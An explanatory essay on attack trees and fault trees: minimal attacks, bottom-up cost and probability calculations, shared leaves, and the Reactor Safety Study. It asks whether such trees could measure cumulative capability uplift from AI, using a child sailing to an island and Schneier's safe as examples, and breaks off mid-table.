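# Attack trees and AND-OR decomposition as measures of cumulative capability uplift

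## The question and its terms

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker can reach a goal. The goal is at the top, the subgoals that lead to it are below, and the steps that lead to each subgoal are below those, down to conditions that the analyst does not break down any further. Engineers draw the same kind of diagram, called a fault tree, for unintended failures. Attack trees became popular in computer security after the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published a magazine article, *Attack Trees* (1999), which begins with a tree for opening a safe.

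Analysts usually draw such a tree to find a system's weaknesses and estimate what an attack on it would cost. They can also use it to study a person, by asking how much of the tree is left given what that person already knows and owns. Coverage is the part of a goal's requirements that an agent, human or AI, already has. If an observer could measure coverage, a parent, an employer or an AI company might be able to set a threshold, a level at which they must act, before the agent reaches it.

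The parts of a task can look innocent when seen one at a time. In American secrecy law, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) addresses this by letting officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that no single item reveals. The rule covers compilations that already exist. It is harder to watch someone collect the items one at a time and judge how close the unfinished collection is to revealing such a connection.

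### A tree with five leaves

Nora is thirteen and lives beside a lake with an island in it. Her father does not want her to go there alone. Over one spring she reads a library book about rigging sails, helps an uncle launch a boat and asks where the boathouse key hangs. None of this worries her father until he thinks about all of it at once, and then he draws a tree:

- Reach the island (OR node)
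  - Get a lift from the neighbour with the motorboat (leaf)
  - Sail the family dinghy (AND node)
    - Have the boathouse key (leaf)
    - Rig the sail (leaf)
    - Launch the boat (leaf)
    - Steer it (leaf)

A leaf is a condition at the bottom of the tree. An AND node is a subgoal that Nora reaches only if all the conditions below it hold, and an OR node is one she reaches if any of them holds. With one letter for each leaf (n for the neighbour, then k, r, l and s), the tree can be written as the formula n ∨ (k ∧ r ∧ l ∧ s), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". If each letter is 1 when its condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, the formula equals 1 when Nora can reach the island.

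| What Nora has | Leaves held | Can she reach the island? | Fewest leaves still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 5 | No | 1 (the lift) |
| Key, rigging, launching | 3 of 5 | No | 1 (the lift, or steering) |
| The lift | 1 of 5 | Yes | 0 |
| Key, rigging, launching, steering | 4 of 5 | Yes | 0 |

Nora can't reach the island with only three of the four leaves under the AND node, but she can with the lift, the single leaf under the OR node. Her father therefore can't learn much about whether she will get there by counting her leaves. Of the ten ways to hold exactly three of the five leaves, the six that include the lift succeed and the other four fail.

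A better description of the tree is the list of its minimal attacks. A minimal attack is a set of leaves that achieves the goal but would fail if any leaf were removed. Nora's tree has two, the lift alone and the four dinghy leaves together. All five leaves would also get her to the island, but that set is not minimal because she doesn't need them all. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) explains that this list is enough because, in a tree of plain AND and OR nodes, an extra step never makes a successful attack fail, so every successful set contains a minimal attack. Fault-tree analysts call the equivalent a minimal cut set, which *Trust a Few* (2026) defines as a minimal set of basic events that together cause the failure at the top of the tree.

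The list also shows how to stop her. A defender has to remove at least one leaf from every minimal attack, and *Trust a Few* treats the smallest ways of doing so as the mirror image of the attacks. Nora's father has four such defences, each of which combines speaking to the neighbour with denying her one of the dinghy leaves. Hiding the key is presumably easier than removing her knowledge of how to rig a sail.

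### Uplift, and uplift that accumulates

Coverage is what a person can do, and uplift is how much of that an AI system adds, compared with the same person without it. An experienced sailor has full coverage of the dinghy branch and may get no uplift, while a beginner may get a lot and still be unable to set out.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express the comparison as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. The people without AI keep their search engines and manuals, so the ratio measures only what the AI system adds to ordinary tools. If Nora rigs the sail correctly in two attempts out of ten with the manual, and in six out of ten with a chatbot's help, her uplift is 3. If she never succeeds with the manual alone, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new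 capability. They also recommend testing the AI system by itself, to see whether the person contributed anything or only passed on its output.

A ratio works across tasks with different scales, but it doesn't show the absolute success rate, which is a weakness for an observer like Nora's father. A rise from one success in a thousand to five in a thousand gives an uplift of 5, and so does a rise from 20 to 100 per cent.

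*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) defines uplift studies in terms of harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it has meant the change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. Policymakers cannot add up findings from studies that measure different things.

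Cumulative uplift appears to have no standard definition. Here it means the combined uplift from many steps, sessions or sources. The gains on single steps do not simply sum. Suppose each of the four dinghy steps succeeds half the time, independently of the others. Nora then reaches the island by dinghy about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). If an AI system raises each step to 80 per cent, her chance rises to 41 per cent. Each step has improved by a factor of 1.6, and her overall chance by a factor of 6.6. But if the system improves only the rigging, launching and steering, and the boathouse stays locked, her chance stays at zero.

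The order of the steps can also matter. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of automation, gives an example with four steps, two that AI does well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, using AI for any of them is not worthwhile. When the two steps that AI does well are adjacent, a person can check both at once, which saves enough to make AI worthwhile. In this model of a firm, two workflows with the same number of steps suited to AI can therefore gain very different amounts from it. The result is not based on data from real attackers.

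### Thresholds on a model and thresholds on an agent

A threshold on a model concerns what the model could supply to anyone who used it. One example is the "non-expert uplift" threshold for biological risks, on which AI developers have converged, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Another is the threshold OpenAI applied in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the company's highest level for cyber risk. Testers can check such a threshold before release without knowing anything about particular users.

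A threshold on an agent concerns what one person, group or AI agent has accumulated from any source, so somebody has to keep a record to apply it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI wrote that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. It announced that its automated checks, which had looked at each interaction alone, would extend to patterns across related interactions. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic said it keeps data for 30 days because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts. Both companies describe searching for patterns of misuse rather than counting prerequisites, so their systems are evidence that developers take the accumulation problem seriously, but not that an attack tree would solve it.

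One policy can contain both types. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models the company has designated for crossing a capability threshold, most recently Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Designation triggers safeguards that work on a window of a customer's past usage.

The two can easily give different answers. A model might be able to teach every leaf of a tree to anyone, while none of its users is collecting them. Nora, however, learned rigging from a book and launching from her uncle, and she found the key on a hook. No single source gave her much, so she would not have exceeded a limit on any one of them. The distinction also applies to AI agents, since a model that could carry out every step of a task may have completed only two of them in a given run.

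### Five conditions for reading the cases

An observer can use an attack tree to judge how near someone is to a goal only if five conditions hold: the tree contains all the routes, the observer can see the leaves, the rule for combining them is right, having a leaf means being able to carry it out, and nearness to the goal tracks risk. These conditions are questions to ask when reading a case, and they don't provide a method or a score.

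Suppose that in August the water drops, a sandbar appears and Nora walks to the island. Her father's tree had no leaf for that, so his estimate was worthless however carefully he tracked the other five. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, point out that a list of minimal attacks is useful only if the tree represents the possible attacks adequately, and Schneier conceded that an analyst may always have forgotten one. Computer scientists have tried to do better by checking trees against a formal description of the system. *Is my attack tree correct?* (2017) defines several grades of fit between a goal and the subgoals beneath it, including cases where the subgoals cover too little or too much. *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* (2026) goes further and derives the tree from the program. The method works out the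 conditions under which the program cannot fail, even with the attacker's actions added, and then negates them. The result includes every combination of actions that might succeed, so the tree is exhaustive by definition, but only for the actions that somebody put into the model. Software can be modelled this way, but it is hard to see where Nora's father would get such a model of the lake.

Observation can fail simply because some steps are hidden from the observer. Nora's father can see whether the key is on its hook, but not the message she sends to the neighbour. It helps to choose leaves with the observer in mind. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) uses leaves that are either single actions or points at which a defender may detect the attacker. Many trees are vaguer. Oliveira and colleagues found that analysts label nodes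 as actions, events, situations and even objects, sometimes within one tree. This matters for monitoring because a camera can record someone taking a key, but an observer has to infer a state such as "knows how to steer".

The combination rule involves more than a choice between AND and OR. Nora has to rig the boat before she sails it, and a plain AND node ignores order; *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation* uses a "sequential AND" node for such cases. Assigning probabilities requires further assumptions. Suppose the lift has a 30 per cent chance of working out and the dinghy 40 per cent. According to Oliveira and colleagues, analysts usually give an OR node the value of its best branch, here 40 per cent, because they assume the attacker will choose it. If Nora can try one and then the other, and the two chances are independent, the figure for the same tree is 58 per cent.

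A person can read about a task and still be unable to do it. Nora's library book may explain steering well and leave her unable to hold a course in a crosswind, because steering depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes with practice and that written instructions do not convey. A simple tree treats each leaf as either present or absent, but people usually have a skill to some degree. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on an attempt to run volunteers through a test protocol, and argues for describing how AI changes what people do instead of treating uplift as a single yes-or-no finding. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of a related problem with test scores, which is that a study with a poor outcome measure may show that scores rose with AI without showing that anyone became more capable.

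Even a complete and accurate tree might measure the wrong thing. By the count in the table's last column, Nora was one leaf from the island both before she had learned anything and after she had learned three leaves. The count also gives equal weight to a missing key, which takes a moment to fetch, and a missing skill, which takes a summer to learn, and it doesn't include what she wants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an AI system's capability as neutral in itself, and as risky only through the intentions and actions of the person who uses it. Most children who can rig, launch and steer a dinghy learned because they like sailing. An alarm set at three leaves would flag everyone in the sailing club and miss a child who had learned nothing and asked the neighbour.

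## Schneier's attack tree for a safe

Schneier gives an attacker four ways into a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place so that it opens easily later. Learning the combination divides further, because the attacker can find it written down or get it from the owner. A shortened version of the tree looks like this:

- Open the safe (OR node)
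  - Pick the lock: impossible, $40,000, special equipment
  - Learn the combination (OR node)
    - Find it written down: impossible, $70,000
    - Get it from the owner (OR node)
      - Threaten the owner: impossible, $60,000
      - Bribe the owner: possible, $20,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND node)
        - Listen in on the owner: possible, $25,000, special equipment
        - Get the owner to say the combination: impossible, $45,000
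  - Cut the safe open: possible, $15,000, special equipment
  - Install the safe improperly: impossible, $120,000

Schneier gives the prices of the bribe and the threats and concludes that only cutting and bribing are possible. The other values are made up to complete the example.

### From the leaves to the goal

Schneier's simplest calculation labels each leaf "possible" or "impossible" and combines the labels at AND and OR nodes in the same way as held and missing leaves in Nora's tree. The attacker can listen in on the owner, but the owner won't say the combination aloud, so eavesdropping is impossible. The same method works for other yes-or-no properties, though the rules for AND and OR can be swapped. For example, an AND node needs special equipment if any of its parts does, while an OR node needs it only if every alternative does.

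An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child (a node directly below it), and an AND node costs the sum of its children. Eavesdropping costs $25,000 + $45,000 = $70,000. Getting the combination from the owner costs $20,000, the price of a bribe, because the other options cost $60,000 and $70,000. Learning the combination also costs $20,000, because finding it written down costs more. The cheapest attack overall is to cut the safe open for $15,000. If the contents are worth $100,000, the defender can ignore improper installation, which would cost the attacker more than that.

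An analyst can also combine the two sorts of value. To find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, the analyst removes picking, cutting and eavesdropping and calculates again, which leaves the bribe, at $20,000. Schneier then imagines that the employer pays the person who knows the combination more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000. The cheapest attack would then be to threaten that person, at $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs. Raising the cost of the bribe beyond $60,000 therefore adds no protection unless the defender also deals with the threats.

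Threatening the owner is impossible in the first calculation but is the attacker's best option in the last. Schneier offers the values as separate illustrations and warns readers not to take them as a description of his own safe. An analyst who applied both sets of values together would instead conclude that the goal costs $80,000, because the bribe would be the only possible attack left that needs no equipment.

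Schneier wanted analysts to combine the tree with knowledge of the attacker. Attackers differ in skill, access, money and willingness to take risks, so different branches matter for different attackers. Bored graduate students, he wrote, don't usually resort to bribery or blackmail. In the tree above, an attacker with $50,000 and no special equipment can open the safe only by bribing the owner, and after the pay rise can't open it at all. This comes close to measuring coverage, but the analyst fixes the attacker's profile before starting, and Schneier describes no way to update it as the attacker learns or buys things, although the arithmetic would allow it. The last column of Nora's table was calculated in the same way as Schneier's costs, with a value of 1 for each leaf she lacked and 0 for each leaf she held.

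Schneier's larger example is a tree for reading email encrypted with the program PGP. The tree contains many routes that are easier than breaking the encryption, so longer encryption keys would hardly have helped, although people worried about key length.

### A tree as a set of attacks

Schneier gave rules for calculating but did not explain when they work. Mauw and Oostdijk did so in 2005, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*. They define an attack as a collection of leaves that together achieve the goal, and the meaning of a tree as the set of all its attacks. Two trees with the same set of attacks therefore mean the same thing, even if they group the steps under different subgoals. The paper's example, a tree of ways to get a free lunch, reduces to six attacks, one of which is ordering a meal and leaving through the bathroom window.

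An analyst can therefore calculate a value by listing every attack, finding the value of each and picking the best. Schneier's method of working from the bottom up is much faster. If a goal has ten subgoals under an AND node, and each subgoal has three alternatives, the tree has 30 leaves but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 attacks.

Mauw and Oostdijk prove that the two ways agree if the AND operation distributes over the OR operation. If △ is the operation at AND nodes and ▽ the operation at OR nodes, the condition is

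x △ (y ▽ z) = (x △ y) ▽ (x △ z).

Both operations must also give the same result whatever the order and grouping of their inputs. For costs, △ is addition and ▽ is the minimum, so the condition that △ distributes over ▽ becomes x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z). If the safe is in a locked room that costs $5,000 to enter, and the attacker can choose between the $20,000 bribe and the $60,000 threats, the bottom-up calculation gives 5,000 + min(20,000, 60,000) = $25,000. The list of attacks has two entries, costing $25,000 and $65,000, so its minimum is also $25,000.

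They also give a value that fails the test, the cost of defending against every attack. To stop an AND node, the defender blocks its cheapest part, so △ is now the minimum. To stop an OR node, the defender has to block every alternative, so ▽ is addition. Suppose it costs $5,000 to secure the room, $20,000 to prevent bribery and $60,000 to prevent threats. Calculated from the bottom up, the defence costs min(5,000, 20,000 + 60,000) = $5,000. On the list, each of the two attacks costs $5,000 to stop, and the total is $10,000 because securing the room is counted twice. The bottom-up figure happens to be the sensible one here, but an analyst can't rely on it because the answer changes when the same tree is redrawn as a flat list.

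Filtering a tree node by node, to answer questions such as "which attacks cost less than $100,000?", is safe only if every part of an attack that passes the filter also passes. Mauw and Oostdijk describe a tree with three leaves that cost 5 each, two of them grouped under a subgoal that costs 10. A filter that keeps everything whose cost is not 10 deletes the subgoal and leaves an "attack" with a single leaf, which does not achieve the goal. If the same tree is drawn without the subgoal, the filter removes nothing. Schneier's own questions meet the condition because no part of an attack can cost more than the whole.

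### Time, skill, probability and several values at once

The same scheme works for other values. The table compares eavesdropping with the bribe, using rules from *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, by Milan Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Carlos Budde and Mariëlle Stoelinga. All the numbers except the price of the bribe are made up.

| Value | Listen in; owner says it | Eavesdropping (AND) | Bribe | Better of the two (OR) |
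|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $25,000; $45,000 | Sum: $70,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Time, one step after the other | 10 days; 30 days | Sum: 40 days | 60 days | 40 days |
| Time, steps in parallel | 10 days; 30 days | Longer: 30 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Skill needed, out of 10 | 6; 4 | Higher: 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 50%; 20% | Product: 10% | 5% | 10% |

The skill rule scores an attack by its hardest step alone, so an attack with ten difficult steps gets the same score as an attack with one. A defender can use that score to judge whether beginners are a threat, but an observer would learn little from it about how far someone has progressed. The probability rule multiplies the chances of success for each step, which is correct only if the steps are independent. The chance that at least one attack works, which was 58 per cent for Nora, doesn't fit the scheme because it depends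 on every successful combination of leaves, not just the minimal attacks. Analysts can still calculate it from the bottom up, but with a different formula.

The last column is also misleading when read downwards, because no single attack combines the $20,000 price, the 30 days and the 10 per cent chance. The price belongs to the bribe and the other two figures to eavesdropping. Analysts deal with this by calculating a Pareto front, the set of attacks that no other attack beats on one value while at least matching them on the rest. On cost and time, the bribe and eavesdropping are both on the front. Threats that took 65 days would not be, since the bribe is cheaper and faster. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that the same algorithms can pass the whole front up the tree instead of a single number. A similar method finds the few cheapest attacks instead of only the cheapest, so the defender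 who raised the safe-owner's pay could have anticipated the $60,000 threats.

The two rows for time differ because some steps have to wait for others. If the attacker must finish setting up the listening before trying to get the owner to say the combination, eavesdropping takes 40 days. A sequential AND node represents this order by requiring its children to succeed from left to right. The analyst then needs a third operation for ordered steps, in addition to the ones for AND and OR.

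When order matters, an extra step can also make a successful attack fail, which never happens in a plain tree. For example, a sequential AND node might have two stages, where the first needs a or b and the second needs b or c. Doing a and then c succeeds. Under the definition that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use, doing b as well makes the attack fail, because b belongs to both stages and can't come before itself. They call this a drawback, but accept it so that the definition covers every tree. They also acknowledge that the definition rules out some reasonable sequences. If a has to come before the pair b and c, it rejects b, a, c, even though the attacker completes the pair only after doing a. An observer using such a tree therefore can't assume that each new leaf leaves a person at least as close to the goal as before.

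Schneier handled the pay rise by changing a number and recalculating, whereas attack-defence trees include the countermeasure in the diagram. Oliveira and colleagues explain that a defence node blocks the attack node linked to it, and that further attack nodes can show how to disable the defence. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) assigns costs to both sides and calculates the Pareto front between them. In the safe example, if attacks with special equipment are excluded and the defender can prevent bribery for $15,000 and threats for $30,000, a defender who spends nothing faces an attack that costs $20,000. Preventing bribery raises the attacker's cost to $60,000, and preventing both raises it to $70,000, the cost of finding the combination written down. Preventing only threats doesn't raise the attacker's cost, because the $20,000 bribe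 is still available.

Many other variants exist. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2014) survey attack trees and related diagrams, and Wideł and colleagues (2019) survey formal methods for analysing them.

### One badge for two doors

Bottom-up calculation can go wrong when one leaf serves two branches. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who must pass a turnstile and then a door to enter an office. To pass the turnstile, the attacker can distract the guard for $30 or forge a badge for $100. To pass the door, the attacker can use a forged badge or follow an employee in for $80. The bottom-up calculation adds the cheaper option at each point to get $30 + $80 = $110, but a single forged badge gets the attacker through both for $100.

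If the badge cost only $20, it would be the cheapest option at both points, and the calculation would count its cost twice, giving $40 instead of $20. Probabilities can also be counted twice. If the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of forging a working badge, and the badge is the best option at both points, the calculation gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent instead of 50. Both errors make the goal look harder to reach than it is, which is more dangerous for anyone watching for a threat than making it look easier.

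Whether $110 is an error depends on what a shared node means. Mauw and Oostdijk use one to show that the attacker performs the step more than once, as would be necessary if the turnstile kept the badge, so $110 is right under their interpretation. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues treat a shared leaf as a step the attacker performs once and uses wherever it appears. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg call the existing frameworks mutually incompatible for this reason. The distinction matters for coverage because a person can use a learned skill in every branch, while a material may run out after one.

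Some values, such as skill level, don't have this problem. If two branches share a step that needs skill 6, the higher of 6 and 6 is still 6. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up method remains correct when repeating a value changes nothing and extra steps never improve the result. *Attack tree metrics are operad algebras* (2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the method to be correct.

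For other values, including cost, their remedy is a binary decision diagram, which fault-tree analysts were already using. It turns the tree into a series of yes-or-no questions about the leaves, always in the same order. For the office it works as follows:

- Does the attacker forge a badge? If yes, the attacker gets in for $100. If no, go on.
- Does the attacker distract the guard? If no, the attack fails. If yes, add $30 and go on.
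- Does the attacker follow an employee in? If no, the attack fails. If yes, add $80, and the attacker gets in for $110.

Every path that ends in success is an attack, and the cheapest path costs $100. Each leaf appears at most once on a path, so the total includes the badge's cost at most once. The diagram merges paths that leave the same leaves to check, which often keeps it small. The method requires that extra steps never improve the value, so it can find the cheapest attack but not the most damaging one.

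The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of leaves. A good order of questions can make the diagram much smaller, but finding the best order is also hard. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared leaves is NP-hard. This means a quick method for every such tree would also give quick methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. An observer needs the smallest attack to calculate the simplest measure of distance, the fewest leaves still missing. Nora's father could find that number by looking at a tree with five leaves, but a computer might not be able to find it in a reasonable time for a large tree with many shared leaves.

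If a subtree connects to the rest of the tree only through its top node, the analyst can calculate its value separately and then treat it as a single leaf. Schneier had recommended a similar approach, hoping that analysts would build libraries of trees and reuse them, so that someone who placed the safe's tree inside a larger one would need to know only the value at its top. For values such as cost, this is reliable only if the safe's tree shares no leaves with the rest of the larger tree. If the same bribe also bought the key to the building, the value at the top of the safe's tree would not be enough.

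### What has been solved since

The 2022 work sorted trees by whether order matters and whether leaves are shared, and provided general methods for three of the four combinations:

| | No shared leaves | Shared leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Order doesn't matter | Bottom-up, fast | Decision diagram, exponential in the worst case |
| Order matters | Bottom-up with a third operation, fast | No efficient general method |

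For the remaining combination, there were methods for particular values and some powerful general techniques, but these were slow. A realistic plan is likely to fall into this group because people do things in order and reuse skills and tools.

Later work has mostly extended the other three. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) considers attacks that do damage at intermediate nodes as well as at the goal. It handles shared nodes with integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, but does not solve the case that combines shared nodes with probabilities. In the 2025 work on attack-defence trees, the bottom-up method took less than a second on average for trees without shared nodes, even those with several hundred nodes. For trees with shared nodes, the decision diagrams handled up to 325 nodes in under 30 minutes. The 2025 work leaves ordered steps for future research.

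Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg handle the shared badge differently. The analyst passes four costs up the tree instead of one for the turnstile and one for the door. These are $0 for getting past neither, $80 for the door alone, $30 for the turnstile alone and $100 for both. The AND node at the top requires both, so its cost is $100. This method works for nearly all the usual values, and the framework should adapt to ordered steps. But the list doubles with every further branch the analyst has to track, and they leave efficient algorithms to later research. The combination of ordered steps and shared leaves therefore still appears to be an open problem.

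Practice may lag behind the theory. *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification*, from November 2026, uses a simple upward calculation of likelihood and impact. It mentions a possible improvement, a query language that would let an analyst search for, say, the smallest attack that avoids a given step.

### Weaknesses that calculation can't repair

A tree can have exact arithmetic and still no agreed meaning. Mantel and Probst, in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, pointed out in 2019 that the goal at the top plays no part in Mauw and Oostdijk's definition, or in several later ones. These definitions settle which attacks a tree lists, but not whether any of those attacks achieves the goal. To decide that, an analyst has to make three choices:

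- whether other actions may come between the steps of the attack (three options)
- whether the goal must hold once or from then on (two options)
- how closely the goal must follow the attack (four options, from no connection at all to immediately after the last step)

The options combine freely, which gives 24 definitions of a successful attack, no two of them equivalent.

Mantel and Probst give the example of a bank robbery in which Eva enters the bank, draws a pistol, takes a million dollars and leaves. On another day, Eva enters and leaves, draws the pistol outside, puts it away, goes back in, takes out a loan of a million dollars and leaves. If any actions may come between the steps, this counts as a successful robbery, since all four steps occur in the right order and Eva ends up with the million. Mantel and Probst compared five earlier methods for building attack trees and found that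 two allow any actions in between, while the other three allow none. They were surprised by how hard it was to tell from the publications which definition each method used. The example also matters for monitoring, because an observer who only ticks off the tree's leaves as they occur would report a robbery when Eva had taken out a loan.

The same choice determines what makes a tree correct. Mantel and Probst call a tree correct if every attack it lists succeeds in at least one possible course of events, and complete if it lists every attack that does. Checking either property requires a definition of success and the full system description that Nora's father lacked for the lake. Even in computer science, one of the five methods uses a weaker standard, under which a tree can be correct without any connection between its attacks and the attacker's goal.

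Node labels can also be unclear. Oliveira and colleagues discuss a published tree with 24 nodes in which one leaf, labelled only "Database", is a complete minimal attack. A reader can't tell what the attacker would do to the database. AND nodes are ambiguous too, because the items below one may be parts of a larger event or causes of it. Oliveira and colleagues suspect that two people drawing trees separately for the same situation would produce completely different ones, though they did not test this.

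Schneier wrote that the numbers on the leaves should come from painstaking research and that they change over time, but his article contains no such research, and its prices are examples. Mauw and Oostdijk leave finding good values to the analyst's creativity. If an analyst knows only a range for each leaf, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues recommend running the calculation once with all the lower limits and once with all the upper limits. For example, if a bribe costs between $10,000 and $50,000 and threats cost between $30,000 and $90,000, the cheapest attack costs between $10,000 and $50,000. The uncertainty about the leaves therefore remains in the result for the goal. Analysts can also give a leaf a fuzzy number, such as "about $20,000", which some values fit better than others. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) reports that the decision-diagram method for handling shared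 leaves does not work with such numbers.

No choice of numbers makes up for a missing branch. Leaving out an alternative, like the sandbar in Nora's lake, can only make the goal look too expensive, while leaving out a requirement, such as getting past a guard dog, makes it look too cheap. The figure at the top is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the cost of an attack. To find forgotten attacks, Schneier suggested giving the tree to someone else, adding whatever they think of, and repeating this for several months if necessary. He expected analysts to improve with practice, but he gave them no way to estimate how many attacks were still missing.

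## Fault trees in the Reactor Safety Study

Engineers had been drawing the same kind of tree for accidents for 37 years when Schneier's article appeared. Bell Labs made the first fault trees in 1962 for the Minuteman missile programme by combining decision trees with Boolean algebra, the arithmetic of true and false. A year later it illustrated the method with the ways a household water heater can fail. Engineers soon applied fault trees to reactors too, but Wellock (2021) explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that they used them only to compare designs. They had few data and worried about unforeseen failures, so they didn't trust the overall probabilities.

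The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) went further and estimated how often an entire power plant would have a catastrophic accident. Reviewers examined that estimate in detail within three years, and the world's reactors have since run long enough to allow a rough comparison with it.

### A number for an accident that had not happened

In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of what a severe reactor accident could do. Its worst case was 3,400 deaths. The AEC put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, based on a poll of experts.

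According to Wellock, attempts in the 1960s to calculate the chance of a major accident produced very different answers. One contractor had so few operating data that it could say only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years. Another estimate, based on judgement and failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC published neither. General Electric later put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called General Electric's figure "nonsense".

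In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a new study. It took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. Congress abolished the AEC before they finished, so its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result.

### How event trees and fault trees fit together

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used event trees to list the ways an accident could unfold, and fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail. An event tree starts with an initial event, such as a burst pipe, and branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. A fault tree traces one failure back to its possible causes. Wellock considers combining the two methods the study's key innovation.

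A water heater is a simpler example. Suppose its thermostat sticks in the "on" position once in 50 years, and the heater has two protections, a cut-off switch and a relief valve. The numbers are made up.

- The thermostat sticks (2 per cent a year)
  - The cut-off switch works: the heater stops
  - The cut-off switch fails
    - The relief valve opens: hot water runs onto the floor
    - The relief valve stays shut (1 per cent): the tank bursts

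The event tree still needs a probability for the failure of the switch, which comes from a fault tree. The switch fails if its contacts have welded together or if the installer wired it wrongly, so the two causes sit under an OR node. If each has a 1 per cent chance, and the two are independent, the rules are:

- AND node: p₁ × p₂
- OR node: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The switch therefore fails with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199. For rare failures, adding the probabilities gives almost the same answer, 0.02. The tank bursts only if the thermostat, switch and valve all fail, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities along the path and gets 0.02 × 0.0199 × 0.01, or about four in a million per year.

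Unlike an attacker picking the best branch, nobody chooses how a switch fails, so every cause under the OR node adds to the total.

A fault tree can estimate the probability of a tank bursting even if nobody has seen it happen. Plumbers see stuck thermostats and corroded valves often enough to count them, and the tree turns those counts into a probability of a burst. Rasmussen's team faced the same problem with core melts, in which the fuel overheats until it liquefies. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. That record could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one per 67 reactor-years. But the team had failure data for pumps, pipes and valves, and estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes.

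The team analysed two plants in detail, one from each of the two main American designs, and traced thousands of accident paths. It added up the probabilities of the paths that ended in a core melt and got about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It stated the uncertainty as a factor of 5 in either direction, which gives a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. For the 100 reactors it expected by 1980, the central estimate meant one chance in 200 of a core melt each year.

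The central estimate was 50 times the one-in-a-million figure that regulators were used to. Wellock reports that the sources of the risk were also a surprise. Small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause contributed more than the large breaks that reactor designers had planned for.

### Parts that fail together

The parts of a machine, like the steps of an attack, are often not independent. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each fails to start once in 1,000 tries. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million tries. But the pumps may share a power cable, a manufacturing defect or a careless mechanic, any of which can make both fail at once. Engineers call this a common cause failure.

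The beta-factor model is a simple correction. It assumes that a fixed share of each pump's failures, β, strikes both pumps at once. With p as the chance that one pump fails, the chance that both do is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If β is 5 per cent, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 51 in a million. That is roughly fifty times the independent figure, even though 95 per cent of each pump's failures are independent of the other pump. Adding a third identical pump is almost useless if the same 5 per cent of failures affects all three, because the risk stays at about 50 in a million. The independent calculation would put it at one in a billion.

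The water heater's two failures may also be linked, because an installer who wires the switch wrongly may also have fitted the valve badly. Nora's 6 per cent chance of reaching the island by dinghy likewise assumed that rigging well and steering well are independent. If children who rig well also tend to steer well, her chance is higher. An AI system's chance of completing every step is also higher than a calculation assuming independence gives if its abilities rise together.

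Rasmussen's team knew about common causes but had little data on them. Its treatment of control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, became notorious. In 1977 the NRC had asked a group of seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reconstructed how the team had estimated the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail:

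| Assumption | Chance that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
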